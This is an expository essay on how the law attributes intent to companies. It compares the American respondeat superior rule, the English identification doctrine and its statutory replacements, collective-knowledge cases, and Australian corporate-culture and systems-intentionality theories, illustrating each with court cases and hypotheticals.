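Suppose each of the insurer's managers privately thinks the receipts rule is silly but defends it in meetings because he assumes the others have a reason for it. On Gilbert's account, the managers may still commit themselves to the rule together by openly defending it, and any of them could then rebuke a colleague who paid a claim without a receipt. On Silver's account, we would have to ask what would make the insurer stop refusing such claims. The end of the fraud didn't, so the fraud is no longer its reason. If complaints or costs wouldn't stop it either, the refusals are hardly an action.

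None of the three accounts implies that the delivery firm intended the crash. Silver holds that an agent does something unintentionally if no reason moved the agent to do it, and the firm had reasons to promise next-day delivery but none to hit a cyclist. But it had a reason to service its vans, and if it was capable of responding to that reason, it may be to blame for not servicing them.

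## The legal approach that looks for a person with the intent

If a delivery firm's van hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the firm without showing that anyone there meant to hurt him. The firm is liable under respondeat superior if the driver was careless and was doing his job at the time. To convict the firm of a crime of intent, a prosecutor has to prove a state of mind as well as an act. Courts usually look for a person who had the intent and then apply a rule that attributes it to the company. American federal courts will use the intent of almost any employee, while English courts long insisted on someone at or near the top.

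### From civil claims to crimes of intent

Most civil claims against companies don't require intent. A builder's merchant that delivers the wrong bricks has broken its contract even if everyone there did their best. Some civil wrongs, such as fraud, do require intent. By the early twentieth century, American courts held employers liable for those too, even if the employee had disobeyed express orders. Justice Day explained the reasoning for the US Supreme Court in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Even if the employer had no part in the employee's malice, he has to pay because the employee was acting for the employer's benefit and in the course of his business, and justice requires the employer to compensate the person who suffered.

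The case before Day was criminal. In 1904, a railway's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per hundred pounds for most of the period at issue. Its traffic managers agreed to give a Detroit dealer, W. H. Edgar & Son, a rate of 18 cents, since the dealer might otherwise have sent the sugar by water. The shippers paid the full rate, then claimed back the difference. The Elkins Act, a federal statute, made such rebates a crime. The jury convicted both the railway and its assistant traffic manager, and the court fined him $6,000 and the railway $108,000.

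The railway argued that the crime couldn't be its own, because neither its directors nor its shareholders had authorised the rebates or had the power to authorise a crime. It also argued that a fine would fall on the shareholders, who were innocent and hadn't had a chance to defend themselves. Day replied that the managers had authority to set rates, and that holding the railway responsible for how they used that authority went "only a step farther" than the civil rule. He added that the railway had profited, and that the laws against rebates hadn't worked while prosecutors could punish only individuals.

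Day also quoted a textbook, Bishop's *New Criminal Law*, which argues that if a corporation can level mountains and run trains, "it can intend to do it". But a thing can level mountains without intending to, as glaciers do. The better argument in the passage is that the law already counts employees' digging and driving as the corporation's, so it could count their purposes as the corporation's too. This is a good reason to think a legislature can adopt such a rule, but it does not show whether the railway itself had a purpose.

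The step from civil to criminal liability also seems larger than Day suggested. A court decides who should bear a loss when it orders an employer to pay damages, but when it convicts the employer of a crime of intent, it also declares that the employer did wrong on purpose.

### What the prosecution has to prove

Justice Pardiwala (2026), in *Sanofi India Ltd. v. Central Bureau of Investigation*, a judgment of the Supreme Court of India, summarises the modern American rule from a 2022 paper by the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. For a company to be guilty of a crime of intent, four things must be true:

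- An employee or other agent did what the crime requires.
- She did it within the scope of her job.
- She meant it, at least partly, to benefit the company.
- She had the state of mind that the crime requires.

Her rank doesn't matter. The company needn't have gained anything, and her main motive may have been to benefit herself.

Suppose Denise, one of forty regional sales managers at a company that makes fire doors, is about to lose an order from a school because the doors' safety certificate has expired. She changes the date on it and emails it to the school. The directors have told all sales staff in writing never to alter a certificate, and they would sack her if they knew. She does it mainly for her bonus, but she gets the bonus only if the company gets the order. Under respondeat superior, the company is guilty of fraud, and the directors' instructions are no defence. If she had stolen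 some doors and sold them for herself, the company wouldn't be guilty, because she wouldn't have meant the theft to benefit the company.

The court attributes Denise's intent to the company, even though the directors had forbidden what she did. If she had misread the date and honestly thought the certificate was valid, neither she nor the company would have committed fraud. Under respondeat superior, a company's intent can therefore differ from what its directors want, and from what everyone else there wants except Denise. But the rule can't give the company an intent to deceive when no employee has one, so a conviction under it is no evidence that a company can intend what no employee intends.

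Kirk Ludwig could accept the conviction without changing his theory. Denise is the company's proxy when she sends a quotation to a school, and the law adds a rule that her state of mind, like her act, counts as the company's. Peter French would probably say that the company didn't intend the fraud, because the fraud didn't fit its policy. He might change his mind if he learned that half the regional managers had been altering certificates for years.

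### The directing mind

English criminal courts could not follow the American approach because of a settled principle that a master does not acquire his servant's guilty mind. They took another reason for saying that a company had intended something from *Lennard's Carrying Company v. Asiatic Petroleum* (1915), a civil case about a ship that sank with its cargo after its defective boiler caused a fire. Under the Merchant Shipping Act, a shipowner was not liable if the loss happened without his "actual fault or privity". The owner here was a company, and Viscount Haldane said that because a company has no mind of its own, the court must look for the person who is its "directing mind and will". That person, whose fault was the company's own, was Mr Lennard, a director who managed the ship and knew, or should have known, about the boiler.

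The leading case on companies and crime is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided in 1971. In September 1969, a Tesco shop in Northwich advertised Radiant washing powder at a reduced price on a poster. The cheap packs ran out one evening, and an assistant filled the shelf with ordinary ones without telling the manager. The manager didn't check the shelf, and wrote in his daily return that all the special offers were "OK". The next day, a pensioner who came in for the cheap powder had to pay the full price, and complained to an inspector.

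Advertising a price lower than the real one was an offence, whatever anyone intended. But Tesco had a defence if it had taken all reasonable care and the offence was the fault of "another person". The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, had to decide whether the shop manager was another person or was, in law, Tesco. The judges agreed that he was another person. Lord Reid said that when certain people act for a company, they act *as* the company, and each one's "mind is the mind of the company". These people are normally the board, the managing director and perhaps other senior officers, plus anyone to whom the board has given full discretion over part of its work. The shop manager was not among them, since he took orders from supervisors and was one of hundreds of Tesco shop managers.

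The judges disagreed about how to identify the people who count as the company. Viscount Dilhorne looked for whoever controls the company's operations, or part of them, without answering to anyone else there. Lord Diplock preferred to read the company's constitution to see who could exercise the company's powers. Lord Pearson said that the manager of an employer's only shop might count if he had full discretion to run it, but that an employer with hundreds of shops can't be expected to manage each one in person.

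Lawyers came to call this approach the identification doctrine. Lord Reid described the personality of a company as something the law attributes "by a fiction". On his account there is only one mind, which belongs to a human being, and the fiction is that it is also the company's. He wasn't offering a theory of company minds, although the doctrine sounds more like one than respondeat superior does. The doctrine resembles Hobbes's view of representatives, and it has the same trouble with the bakery chain, whose directors voted for a shop that all of them opposed.

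### When the right person depends on the rule

In *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v. Securities Commission* (1995), Lord Hoffmann argued that judges had taken Haldane's phrase too seriously. Meridian's chief investment officer, Koo, and a colleague improperly used funds that Meridian managed to buy shares in a New Zealand company, as part of a scheme to take over that company and use its assets. New Zealand law required anyone who knew that they had become a substantial shareholder to announce it at once. Meridian announced nothing, because its board and managing director did not know about the purchase.

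Meridian appealed to the Privy Council in London, arguing that Koo couldn't be its directing mind because he worked under the managing director's supervision. Hoffmann thought that whether Koo was the directing mind was the wrong question. In Pardiwala's account, Hoffmann distinguished three sources of rules about whose acts count as a company's. The first is the company's constitution and company law, which include the rule that a board's vote is the company's decision. The second is the ordinary law of agency, under which a purchasing manager's signature binds her company. The third is the particular statute being applied. If the first two sources don't give a sensible result under that statute, a court can work out from its wording and purpose whose state of mind Parliament meant to count.

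The New Zealand statute was meant to make share ownership public quickly in a fast-moving market, so the knowledge that counted was that of whoever had the authority to buy the shares. Hoffmann said that if only the board's knowledge counted, companies would have an incentive to pay as little attention as possible to their investment managers. Koo's knowledge therefore counted as Meridian's, even though he had hidden the purchase from his employers.

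Under a different statute, the right person might be someone else. Hoffmann contrasted *Tesco* with a 1995 case in which suppliers of ready-mixed concrete had promised a court not to make certain restrictive agreements. Some executives at one company made one anyway, although its board had told employees not to. The House of Lords held the company in contempt, because such promises would have little effect if a company could escape liability whenever its board didn't know about a breach. But Hoffmann said that a company isn't necessarily guilty of manslaughter when an employee kills someone by driving its lorry recklessly.

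Hoffmann wrote that there is "in fact no such thing as the company as such", only rules about whose acts count. French started from similar rules and concluded that companies have intentions of their own. But Hoffmann was deciding who had to file a notice, and he didn't need the rules to create an intention because Koo already had all the knowledge that the statute required. *Meridian* shows how much a court can decide without company minds, but it doesn't prove that they are a fiction.

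### Barclays and the authority to do the deal

The prosecution of Barclays over its dealings with Qatar was an important test of the identification doctrine. During the 2008 financial crisis, the bank raised money from investors, including Qatar. According to the published documents, Qatar was getting the same terms as everyone else. Prosecutors alleged that Barclays had secretly agreed to pay Qatar much more and had disguised the extra payments as advisory fees. They charged the bank and several executives, including its chief executive, John Varley, and its finance director.

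Barclays asked the Crown Court to dismiss the charges against it, so the judge had to assume that everything the prosecutors alleged was true. He still dismissed the charges, and in 2018 the High Court refused to revive them. The board and one of its committees had kept the final say over the fundraising. The executives could negotiate, but they had no authority "to do the deal", so they weren't the bank's directing mind for that transaction. The courts also refused to find a special rule in the Fraud Act, partly because the Act's purpose is broad, and partly because the committee had done its job properly and the executives had allegedly deceived it. The cases against the individuals continued and ended in acquittals.

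Before *Barclays*, lawyers generally assumed that a chief executive's intent counted as the company's because of his position. After the decision, he also needed full authority over the particular transaction for his intent to count. Oddly, this makes the company guilty if he persuades the board to approve a fraud by telling it the truth, but may let the company escape conviction if he hides the truth from the board, even though the victims lose just as much.

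The courts had a reason for caution. A company with a working approval procedure has done something to prevent fraud, and it seems harsh to convict it because one officer got round the procedure. Lord Justice Davis said in the High Court that if companies ought to be easier to prosecute, Parliament should change the law.

### The senior manager test

Parliament has since done so twice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability* explains that, from 26 December 2023, a company was guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager committed it while acting within her actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which came into force on 29 June 2026, extends this test to all crimes. It applies to offences committed on or after that date, according to Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026*.

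A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in decisions about all or a substantial part of a company's activities. A chief executive in Varley's position would almost certainly qualify, and prosecutors would no longer need to show that the board had given him complete control of a transaction.

In other respects the new rule is strict. Hargreaves (2026), in *Section 250*, notes that a company has no defence even if it took every reasonable precaution. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability to all* (2026) warns that a company can be liable even when it is the victim of its own manager's crime. Here the British rule goes further than the American one, which requires the employee to have meant to benefit the company at least in part. But prosecutors must still show that a senior manager committed the offence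 and had any intent it requires.

### A charge against Sanofi and nobody else at Sanofi

On 7 September 2026, the Supreme Court of India considered whether prosecutors could charge a company with a crime of intent without charging any of its people. Sanofi India had sold medicines to a project run by the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre. Prosecutors alleged that a medical officer there, Dr P. Anand, had steered orders to Sanofi by excluding competitors, passing over lower bids and wrongly describing some products as available only from Sanofi. They said this had cost the centre 353,361 rupees and that Sanofi had paid Anand 42,750 rupees. They charged Anand and the company with conspiracy and other offences, but did not charge any Sanofi employee.

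Sanofi argued that a company can conspire only through a person, so the court should dismiss the charges unless prosecutors named one. Indian courts had already accepted that a company could be guilty of a crime of intent. But the Supreme Court had never explained how a company comes to have that intent, and Pardiwala thought he had to do so before he could answer Sanofi.

He rejected the American rule, because Indian criminal law doesn't generally make one person answerable for another's crime. Following *Barclays*, he set out a test in three stages, and a court moves on to the next stage only if it hasn't found a reason to attribute the person's act and state of mind to the company:

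1. Do the company's constitution or the rules of company law give this person the power to do the act?
2. If not, did the company delegate that power to her, with real discretion over how to use it? Someone who only signs a contract after the board has settled its terms does not qualify.
3. If not, does the purpose of the law that she broke require her act and state of mind to count as the company's anyway? If the law has a broad purpose, the answer may depend on the facts of the case.

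A senior position isn't enough by itself, though it can weigh heavily at the third stage. Even if a person passes one of the stages, the company can argue that her act shouldn't count as its own, for example because she was defrauding it.

Pardiwala objects to the American rule and holds that under his own test a company is liable for what it did itself, not for what somebody else did. The contrast is not clear-cut, because in both systems a court starts with one person's intent and applies a rule that counts it as the company's. He also says that respondeat superior might be an independent way of attributing acts, and that the distinction between such attribution and vicarious liability almost disappears. In practice, his test will usually count fewer people's intent as the company's.

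He said that a company can have mens rea (a guilty mind) only by attribution, and that a court must find the required state of mind "in full, within at least one natural person". More than one person may have it, but a court can't combine parts of it held by different people.

Sanofi still lost. Pardiwala held that a charge can survive an early attempt to dismiss it even if prosecutors haven't named the guilty person. Someone who complains about a company often knows only that somebody there did it, and even a full investigation may not reveal who. At this stage it is enough for the allegations to show that some people acted for the company, that their actions relate to the offence, and that it isn't absurd or inherently improbable that the required intent was present. He left attribution for the trial and did not decide whether prosecutors must name someone at a later stage.

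### Nobody identified and nobody guilty

Sanofi's argument confused whether some individual had the intent with whether that individual can be identified. Suppose only two directors of a building firm have keys to its safe. Cash disappears from the safe and turns up in a planning officer's desk with a note about the firm's application. Each director blames the other, and nobody can tell which of them paid the bribe, but one of them did so intentionally. Either director's intent would count as the firm's, so a court could be sure that the firm was guilty without knowing which director was responsible.

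At the toy company, only the chemist knew that the paint was poisonous, and only the designer knew that it went on teething rings. Better evidence would settle who paid the bribe in the earlier case, but even an investigator who could read every mind at the toy company would find nobody who knew that the rings were poisonous.

The building firm is an easy case, because both suspects are directors. If the keyholders had been a director and a cleaner, a court applying the identification doctrine would have to know which of them paid the bribe. This may be why Pardiwala's ruling was limited to an early stage of the case. Under respondeat superior, which of them paid might matter less, if both their jobs included handling the firm's cash.

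An American jury faced this problem in 2002, at the trial of Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited the energy company Enron. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), regulators began asking questions about Enron in October 2001, and people at Andersen repeatedly told staff to follow the firm's policy on keeping and destroying documents. Staff then shredded many documents. On 9 November, the day after Andersen received a subpoena, a secretary sent round an email that said "No more shredding." Prosecutors charged the firm with corruptly persuading its employees to withhold documents from official proceedings. Andersen was a partnership rather than a company, but its trial raised the same question of whose intent counted.

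After seven days the jurors said they were deadlocked. Judge Melinda Harmon then ruled that they didn't all have to blame the same person, as long as they all believed that someone at Andersen had "acted knowingly and with corrupt intent" (PBS, 2002). In Fox News' *Andersen Judge Answers Key Jury Question*, Andersen's lawyer complained that the ruling gave the jurors a way out of the deadlock. They convicted the firm the next day.

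The ruling allows something very like the discursive dilemma. Suppose there are four suspects, and a different three of the twelve jurors blame each one. If the jurors voted on each suspect separately, every vote would be nine to three in the suspect's favour, even though all twelve jurors agree that somebody at the firm is guilty. But the disagreement is among the jurors, not inside the firm. Each juror must still believe that one particular person, or at least some person, had all of the corrupt intent. The ruling didn't permit a juror to combine one employee's knowledge of the investigation with another's innocent order to clear out old files.

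All twelve jurors said afterwards that they had agreed on the same employee, whom they didn't name, and CBS News concluded that the fuss over the ruling may have been unnecessary. In 2005 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction for other reasons. The judge's instructions had let the jurors convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely" believed that it was acting lawfully, and even if they found no link between the shredding and a particular official proceeding. So the case leaves open whether jurors must agree on the guilty person.

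### The forged certificate under each rule

Denise's forgery shows how much the rules differ. The table gives the likely result for the fire-door company if someone sends the school an out-of-date certificate, depending on who sent it and what they knew.

| | American federal courts | England before December 2023 | The UK now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denise forges the date | Guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty, as she runs one region of forty |
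| The national head of sales forges it | Guilty | Guilty only if he had full authority over the order | Guilty |
| Denise or her assistant forged it, but nobody can tell which | Probably guilty | Not guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Denise misreads the date and sends it in good faith | Not guilty of fraud | Not guilty of fraud | Not guilty of fraud |

Critics of respondeat superior usually say it is too broad. The company is guilty even though the directors told Denise not to alter certificates, and it would still be guilty if they had also trained her, checked her work and sacked the last person who tried it. In a firm with a hundred thousand employees, somebody will probably commit a crime every year that is partly for the firm's benefit, so a conviction may be very weak evidence of how the firm behaves.

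Its defenders can reply that the directors also chose the bonus scheme, and may have set a sales target that Denise could reach only by cheating. They can add that written orders are easy to issue, so if one were enough to protect a company, every company would issue one. This was the worry behind the ready-mixed concrete case, where the board's instructions didn't protect the company. It seems to me a good argument against treating an order as a complete defence, but a weak one for ignoring what the directors did to make sure people obeyed it. The Law Commission considered respondeat superior and rejected it as a model for England and Wales.

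Critics of the identification doctrine complain that it is too easy on large firms. If the fire-door company were a one-man business and the owner forged the certificate, he would plainly be its directing mind. If the company had forty regions and three layers of managers, the same forgery by the person who deals with the school would no longer count as the company's. A Conservative MP, Charles Fletcher-Cooke, made this complaint within weeks of the *Tesco* decision. According to Hansard (1971), the official record of Parliament, he told the minister that nobody had expected a concern of that size "to escape simply by blaming one of its managers". The minister thought that the decision hadn't significantly weakened the law.

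The senior manager test partly addresses the complaint, since it covers the head of sales. But a smaller share of people in a large firm run a substantial part of it, and Denise is still too junior. Extending the test to more junior employees would cover more people like her, but it would also make the rule more like the American one.

Moving the line wouldn't help if nobody has the whole of the required state of mind, which is more likely in a large firm than a small one. Pardiwala reports this as the main remaining criticism of the new British law. Suppose Denise thinks that the certificate is current. A technician in another building knows that it has expired, but doesn't know that anybody is still sending it out. The school gets the same worthless certificate as before, and the company has no intent to deceive under either rule.

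## The legal approach that looks for fault in the organisation

In the fire-door case, Denise knew that she was sending the school a certificate, and the technician knew that it had expired. American prosecutors could argue from a doctrine called collective knowledge, under which a company knows the sum of what its employees separately know. The fire-door company would then have known that it was sending out an expired certificate. Whether it also meant to deceive the school is a harder question, and American courts have mostly refused to settle it by adding up employees' states of mind. Britain and Australia have laws that judge a company by how it runs its affairs, so a court there may not need to find a guilty employee.

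### What the Bank of New England knew

In the 1980s, American banks had fifteen days to report any cash transaction of more than $10,000. Between May 1983 and July 1984, a customer, James McDonough, made thirty-one withdrawals above that threshold from one branch of the Bank of New England. Each time, he handed a single teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and took all the cash in one bundle. The bank reported none of the withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena. Prosecutors charged the bank, McDonough and two head tellers, Carol Orlandella and Patricia Murphy. None of the three people was convicted, but the jury found the bank guilty on thirty-one counts.

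The crime was wilfully failing to report, so the bank was guilty only if it knew about its duty and broke it on purpose. The trial judge told the jurors they could find that the bank knew if a single employee knew that withdrawals like McDonough's had to be reported. They could also add together what different employees knew. If one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second knew another part and a third knew the rest, she told them, "the bank knows them all."

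The bank complained that this would convict it for having a poor communications network. The First Circuit, a federal appeal court, rejected the complaint in *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). Judge Bownes wrote that the instruction was "not only proper but necessary" because large companies divide knowledge among their staff. Without such a rule, a company could protect itself by preventing its departments from sharing information. But the rule also applies to a company whose departments failed to share information by accident.

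A conviction required wilfulness as well as knowledge, and the trial judge dealt with wilfulness separately. The jurors could find that an employee had wilfully failed to file a report, or that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its obligations. To judge the bank's indifference, they were to consider how it trained its staff, checked on them and responded to warnings.

There was evidence of both. A former teller, Simona Wong, testified that Murphy knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Staff thought McDonough was a bookmaker and suspected he was trying to avoid the rule. In August 1984, investigators told the bank that the withdrawals were reportable. The bank still had time to report the latest one, from 31 July, but didn't.

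The case therefore supports corporate intent less strongly than its fame suggests. If Wong was right, one person at the bank had both the knowledge and the intent on at least one occasion. But Wong described only one deliberate choice, and the jury convicted on thirty-one counts. The jurors may have inferred that Murphy made the same choice every time, or they may have relied on the bank's indifference. A bank can be seriously at fault for not caring whether it files a report without having decided not to file it.

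### Adding knowledge and adding intent

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on rules for recycling radioactive material. It certified that it had no conflicts of interest while working for companies involved in such recycling. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which makes contractors pay triple damages for claims they know are false. The trial judge told the jurors to combine what all SAIC's employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The jurors decided that SAIC had knowingly made sixty false claims. The judgment came to about $6.5 million, although the jurors awarded only $78 for breach of contract.

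In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another federal appeal court, the D.C. Circuit, ordered a new trial. Judge Tatel pointed out that the jury instruction let jurors find that SAIC knew its claims were false even if nobody there knew about both the contract and the other work, and even if SAIC had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. Quoting an earlier decision, he objected to "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". His court had already said, in a case against Air France, that several employees' negligence cannot add up to a wrongful corporate intent.

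The fire-door company shows why intent is harder to combine across employees than knowledge. We can put Denise's information and the technician's in the same file, and anyone who reads it will see that the certificate is worthless. But Denise emailed the certificate because she mistakenly believed it was current, and the file leaves that out. An intent to deceive would have to guide what the company did, and nobody there acted on what is in the file.

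Tatel did not require a guilty individual in every case. Under the False Claims Act, a company "knows" a claim is false if it acts in deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard of the truth. He said the jurors could have concluded from SAIC's "systems and structure" that it had done so. If the fire-door company had received several warnings about old certificates and still had nobody checking them, a court could call it reckless without pretending it knew about this particular certificate.

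Shareholders who sue for fraud face a similar problem, because they have to show that a company misled them knowingly or recklessly. In *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008), investors accused a telecoms equipment maker of misleading them about demand for its products. Judge Richard Posner rejected the idea of a collective intent to deceive. He explained that a junior employee may make an honest mistake and an executive may carelessly repeat it in public, so the statement is false even though nobody has committed fraud.

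Posner allowed that investors may not have to name the guilty person. He imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Somebody senior must have approved the announcement and known it was false. Like the building firm with two keys to its safe, the company has a guilty person whom outsiders can't identify.

The Sixth Circuit's decision in *Omnicare* (2014) set out whose state of mind counts when a company makes a false statement to investors. These people include whoever made the statement, anyone who helped to prepare it, supplied information for it or approved it, and directors and senior managers who endorsed or tolerated it afterwards. The statement isn't fraudulent just because an employee in another department knew the truth.

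By March 2026, the US Justice Department was moving away from collective knowledge too. According to Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, two senior officials said at a conference in December 2025 that prosecutors should generally pursue a company only if they also have enough evidence to charge an individual. One of them, Matthew Galeotti, said the department did not want to hold companies liable for knowledge scattered among their staff, though he allowed for exceptions.

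Nyquist and colleagues work for a law firm that defends companies, and they welcome the change. But they think it makes little practical difference, since courts had hardly ever convicted a company on this basis. They discuss PG&E, a Californian gas company. In 2015, a judge refused to dismiss charges against PG&E after prosecutors told a grand jury that jurors could consider the actions of all the company's employees. At trial, the jury instructions were narrower, and PG&E could be guilty of acting wilfully only if a particular employee had acted wilfully.

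### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The chief officer, who should have made sure he did it, had gone to the bridge. The captain couldn't see the doors and assumed they were closed because nobody had told him otherwise.

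Mr Justice Sheen, who led the official inquiry, blamed all three men, but he also blamed the managers ashore. Another of the company's ferries had sailed with its doors open in 1983 because the man who should have closed them was asleep. Captains had asked for a light on the bridge to show whether the doors were closed, and some managers had treated the request as a joke. The directors didn't properly understand their own duties. Sheen concluded that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom.

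Prosecutors charged the company and seven people with manslaughter. In 1990, Mr Justice Turner accepted that a company could commit manslaughter, but under the identification doctrine it could do so only through someone senior enough to count as the company. He found too little evidence that any such person had been reckless, and he refused to add one person's failings to another's. He told the jury to acquit the company.

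If one director had been in charge of safety and had ignored the captains' requests, the prosecutors would have had a better case. The company was harder to convict because it had organised itself so badly that no particular person was responsible for its failures.

Parliament eventually changed the test for companies. Under the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, an organisation is guilty if the way its activities are "managed or organised" causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of its duty of care. A breach is gross if the organisation's conduct falls far below what could reasonably be expected of it. Jurors may consider whether its "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" encouraged breaches of safety law. They don't have to find that any individual committed manslaughter, so they could consider the missing light, the rejected requests and the confusion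 over duties together.

The Act still requires that the way senior managers ran the organisation was a substantial element in the breach. This is easier to prove in a small firm, where the person who runs the business may also have given the fatal order. The first company convicted under the Act, in 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical, a tiny firm whose geologist died when a pit collapsed on him.

The Act avoids the question of corporate intent. To convict an organisation, a jury must find that it was grossly careless. In a case like the ferry company's, the jury would not have to find that the company wanted or intended to sail with its doors open.

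### Corporate culture in the Australian Criminal Code

Australia's Criminal Code of 1995 goes further by applying an organisational test to crimes of intent. If a crime requires intention, knowledge or recklessness, section 12.3 attributes that state of mind to a company that expressly, tacitly or impliedly authorised or permitted the crime. Prosecutors can prove this through the conduct of the company's board or senior managers. They can also show that the company had a corporate culture that "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to non-compliance" with the relevant law, or that it failed to create and maintain one that required compliance.

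The Code defines a corporate culture as "an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice" in the company as a whole or in the part where the crime took place. The officials who proposed this definition drew on the work of Peter French and others. Under it, a court can look past the official rules. If half of the fire-door company's regional managers altered certificates, and those who refused never met their sales targets, the directors' written order would be poor evidence of the company's culture.

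Prosecutors have rarely used these provisions. Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, writes in *Catching the corporate conscience* (2022) that they have "largely failed" as a way of holding companies liable, though they have strongly influenced how Australian companies and regulators try to prevent crime. One obstacle is that Parliament excluded the provisions from competition law and much of financial services law, where large companies often get into trouble. According to Bant, prosecutors also don't know what evidence would prove a culture, and it is unclear how a culture amounts to a specific state of mind such as intention.

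The second problem would arise if the fire-door company's sales staff were always too rushed to read the dates on certificates. That culture would lead to false statements, but it would be strange to conclude that the company intends to deceive its customers.

The Code treats negligence more simply. If no individual employee was negligent, a court can add together the conduct of any number of them and ask whether the company was negligent as a whole. The toy company could be negligent in this way. Adding conduct together makes more sense for negligence than for intent, because negligence doesn't depend on what anyone was aiming at.

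### Bant's theory that systems embody intentions

Bant developed the theory of systems intentionality to provide the missing connection between how a company works and what it intends. She argues that a company has no natural mind, so it has to act through systems that coordinate people and machines. In her view, these systems both show what the company intends and constitute its intention.

Bant's usual example is a recipe. If a cook follows a recipe for a cake, we can tell that she means to bake one, even if a machine beats the eggs or a spiteful helper folds in the flour because he thinks this will ruin the cake. But if she keeps producing pancakes from what she calls a cake recipe, and starts to sell them, then she means to make pancakes. Similarly, Bant gives more weight to what a company regularly does than to its official policies.

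Suppose a company sells insurance for mobile phones. The first month is free, and after that the customer pays £9 a month until she cancels. The company used to send each customer a text just before the first payment, and a third of customers then cancelled. Last year it stopped sending the texts, and its income rose. The sales staff earn a commission on every customer who pays for two months, and their script mentions the payments only if the customer asks. The company refunds one month's payment to anyone who complains, but nobody counts the complaints.

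Perhaps no employee intended to charge people who had forgotten about the insurance. The manager who thought of the free month wanted to attract customers. An engineer turned off the texts because she had been told to cut messaging costs. The sales staff read the script they were given, and the finance department saw only the total income.

Bant would look at how the parts work together. The company at least intends to take the payments, because that is what the system does when it works properly. It also knows the system's main features, including that payments start automatically and that no text goes out, since it could hardly run the system without knowing them. If the system is apt to charge forgetful customers, and always or usually does so, Bant thinks a court may find that the company also intended those charges.

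The company can reply that it made a mistake, but it would have to show that the system had failed to work as designed, for instance because a software update had accidentally turned off the texts. Its reaction would also matter. If it restored the texts and refunded everyone as soon as it found out, the mistake was probably genuine. If it received complaints for two years and changed nothing, Bant would treat that inaction as part of the system and as further evidence of what the company intended.

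Australian courts sometimes reasoned this way before Bant proposed her theory. In one case she discusses, a company called National Exchange wrote to people who had recently received shares and offered to buy the shares for much less than they were worth. The second page of the offer gave a correct range of values, but 257 shareholders accepted anyway. The plan could make money only if some recipients didn't understand what they were selling, so the judges could tell from its design that National Exchange was relying on such people.

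### What the High Court of Australia said

Captain Cook College offered online courses under a government loan scheme. The government paid a student's fees to the college if the student was still enrolled on a certain date, and the student then owed the government the money. The college paid recruiters to find students, and it knew that some signed up people who were unsuitable or didn't realise they had enrolled. It therefore had safeguards, such as phoning new students, and about half the students withdrew before the payment date. The college then removed the safeguards, and its income rose sharply.

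In *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2024), the High Court of Australia dismissed the college's appeal against a finding that it had acted unconscionably. The official summary of the case describes the safeguards as a response to known risks. According to Bant's *Rethinking Corporate Groups* (2025), two of the seven judges separately used reasoning consistent with her theory, and two others arguably supported one of those two. Justice Gordon, who cited Bant's work, wrote that companies "'think' and act through systems". She held that the college had removed the safeguards to profit at the students' expense, knowing what would happen to them.

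Justice Edelman accepted that the college may not have wanted to enrol unsuitable students as an end in itself, but he thought it had chosen to do so as a means of making money. Choosing something as a means is enough to intend it, though perhaps not to want it. The college earned money from unsuitable students only if they stayed enrolled, so keeping them enrolled was part of its plan.

The two judges may have disagreed about which systems count. Edelman referred to systems built with the authority of senior people who control the company. Bant worries that this would bring back the search for a responsible individual. She prefers Gordon's view that a system can also develop gradually as a practice. The difference would matter at the phone insurer if no senior manager had approved the whole arrangement.

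In *The game is up for corporate fraudsters*, Bant calls the reasoning about the college "undeniable", but the case was not a hard test of her theory. It was a civil case about unconscionable conduct, which doesn't always require an intent to harm. The court also upheld a finding that Mr Wills, the college's acting chief executive for part of the period, was knowingly concerned in what it did, so a court could have held the college responsible by a more traditional route, based on his knowledge. The legal magazine LSJ still says that a company can think and act only through people, although it notes that the High Court has accepted the new approach in appropriate cases.

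An earlier case about a college called Empower comes closer to a real test. Empower used untrained recruiters who earned commission and attracted students in poor areas with free laptops. The regulator did not allege that any officer of the college knew about any particular recruiter's misconduct. The judge still found that Empower's system was unconscionable, but she described it as showing "callous indifference" to consumer protection, which is closer to recklessness than to intent. The court did find intent in the Captain Cook case, but a senior person there knew what was going on, which nobody had proved about Empower.

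### Diamantis's proposals

In *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), the American legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis proposed that jurors should infer a company's state of mind the way they infer a human defendant's, from what it did and the circumstances in which it did it. They would consider the company's conduct as a whole instead of looking for an employee with the required state of mind. Diamantis drew on evidence that people readily ascribe beliefs and intentions to organisations. Bant thinks that her own theory needs no such inference, because a company's system already embodies its intention.

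Diamantis's method works well for the phone insurer. Suppose a woman running her own business reminded customers about their payments, saw a third of them cancel, stopped the reminders and kept the extra money. Most jurors would infer that she meant to profit from people's forgetfulness, and Diamantis would let them infer the same about the company.

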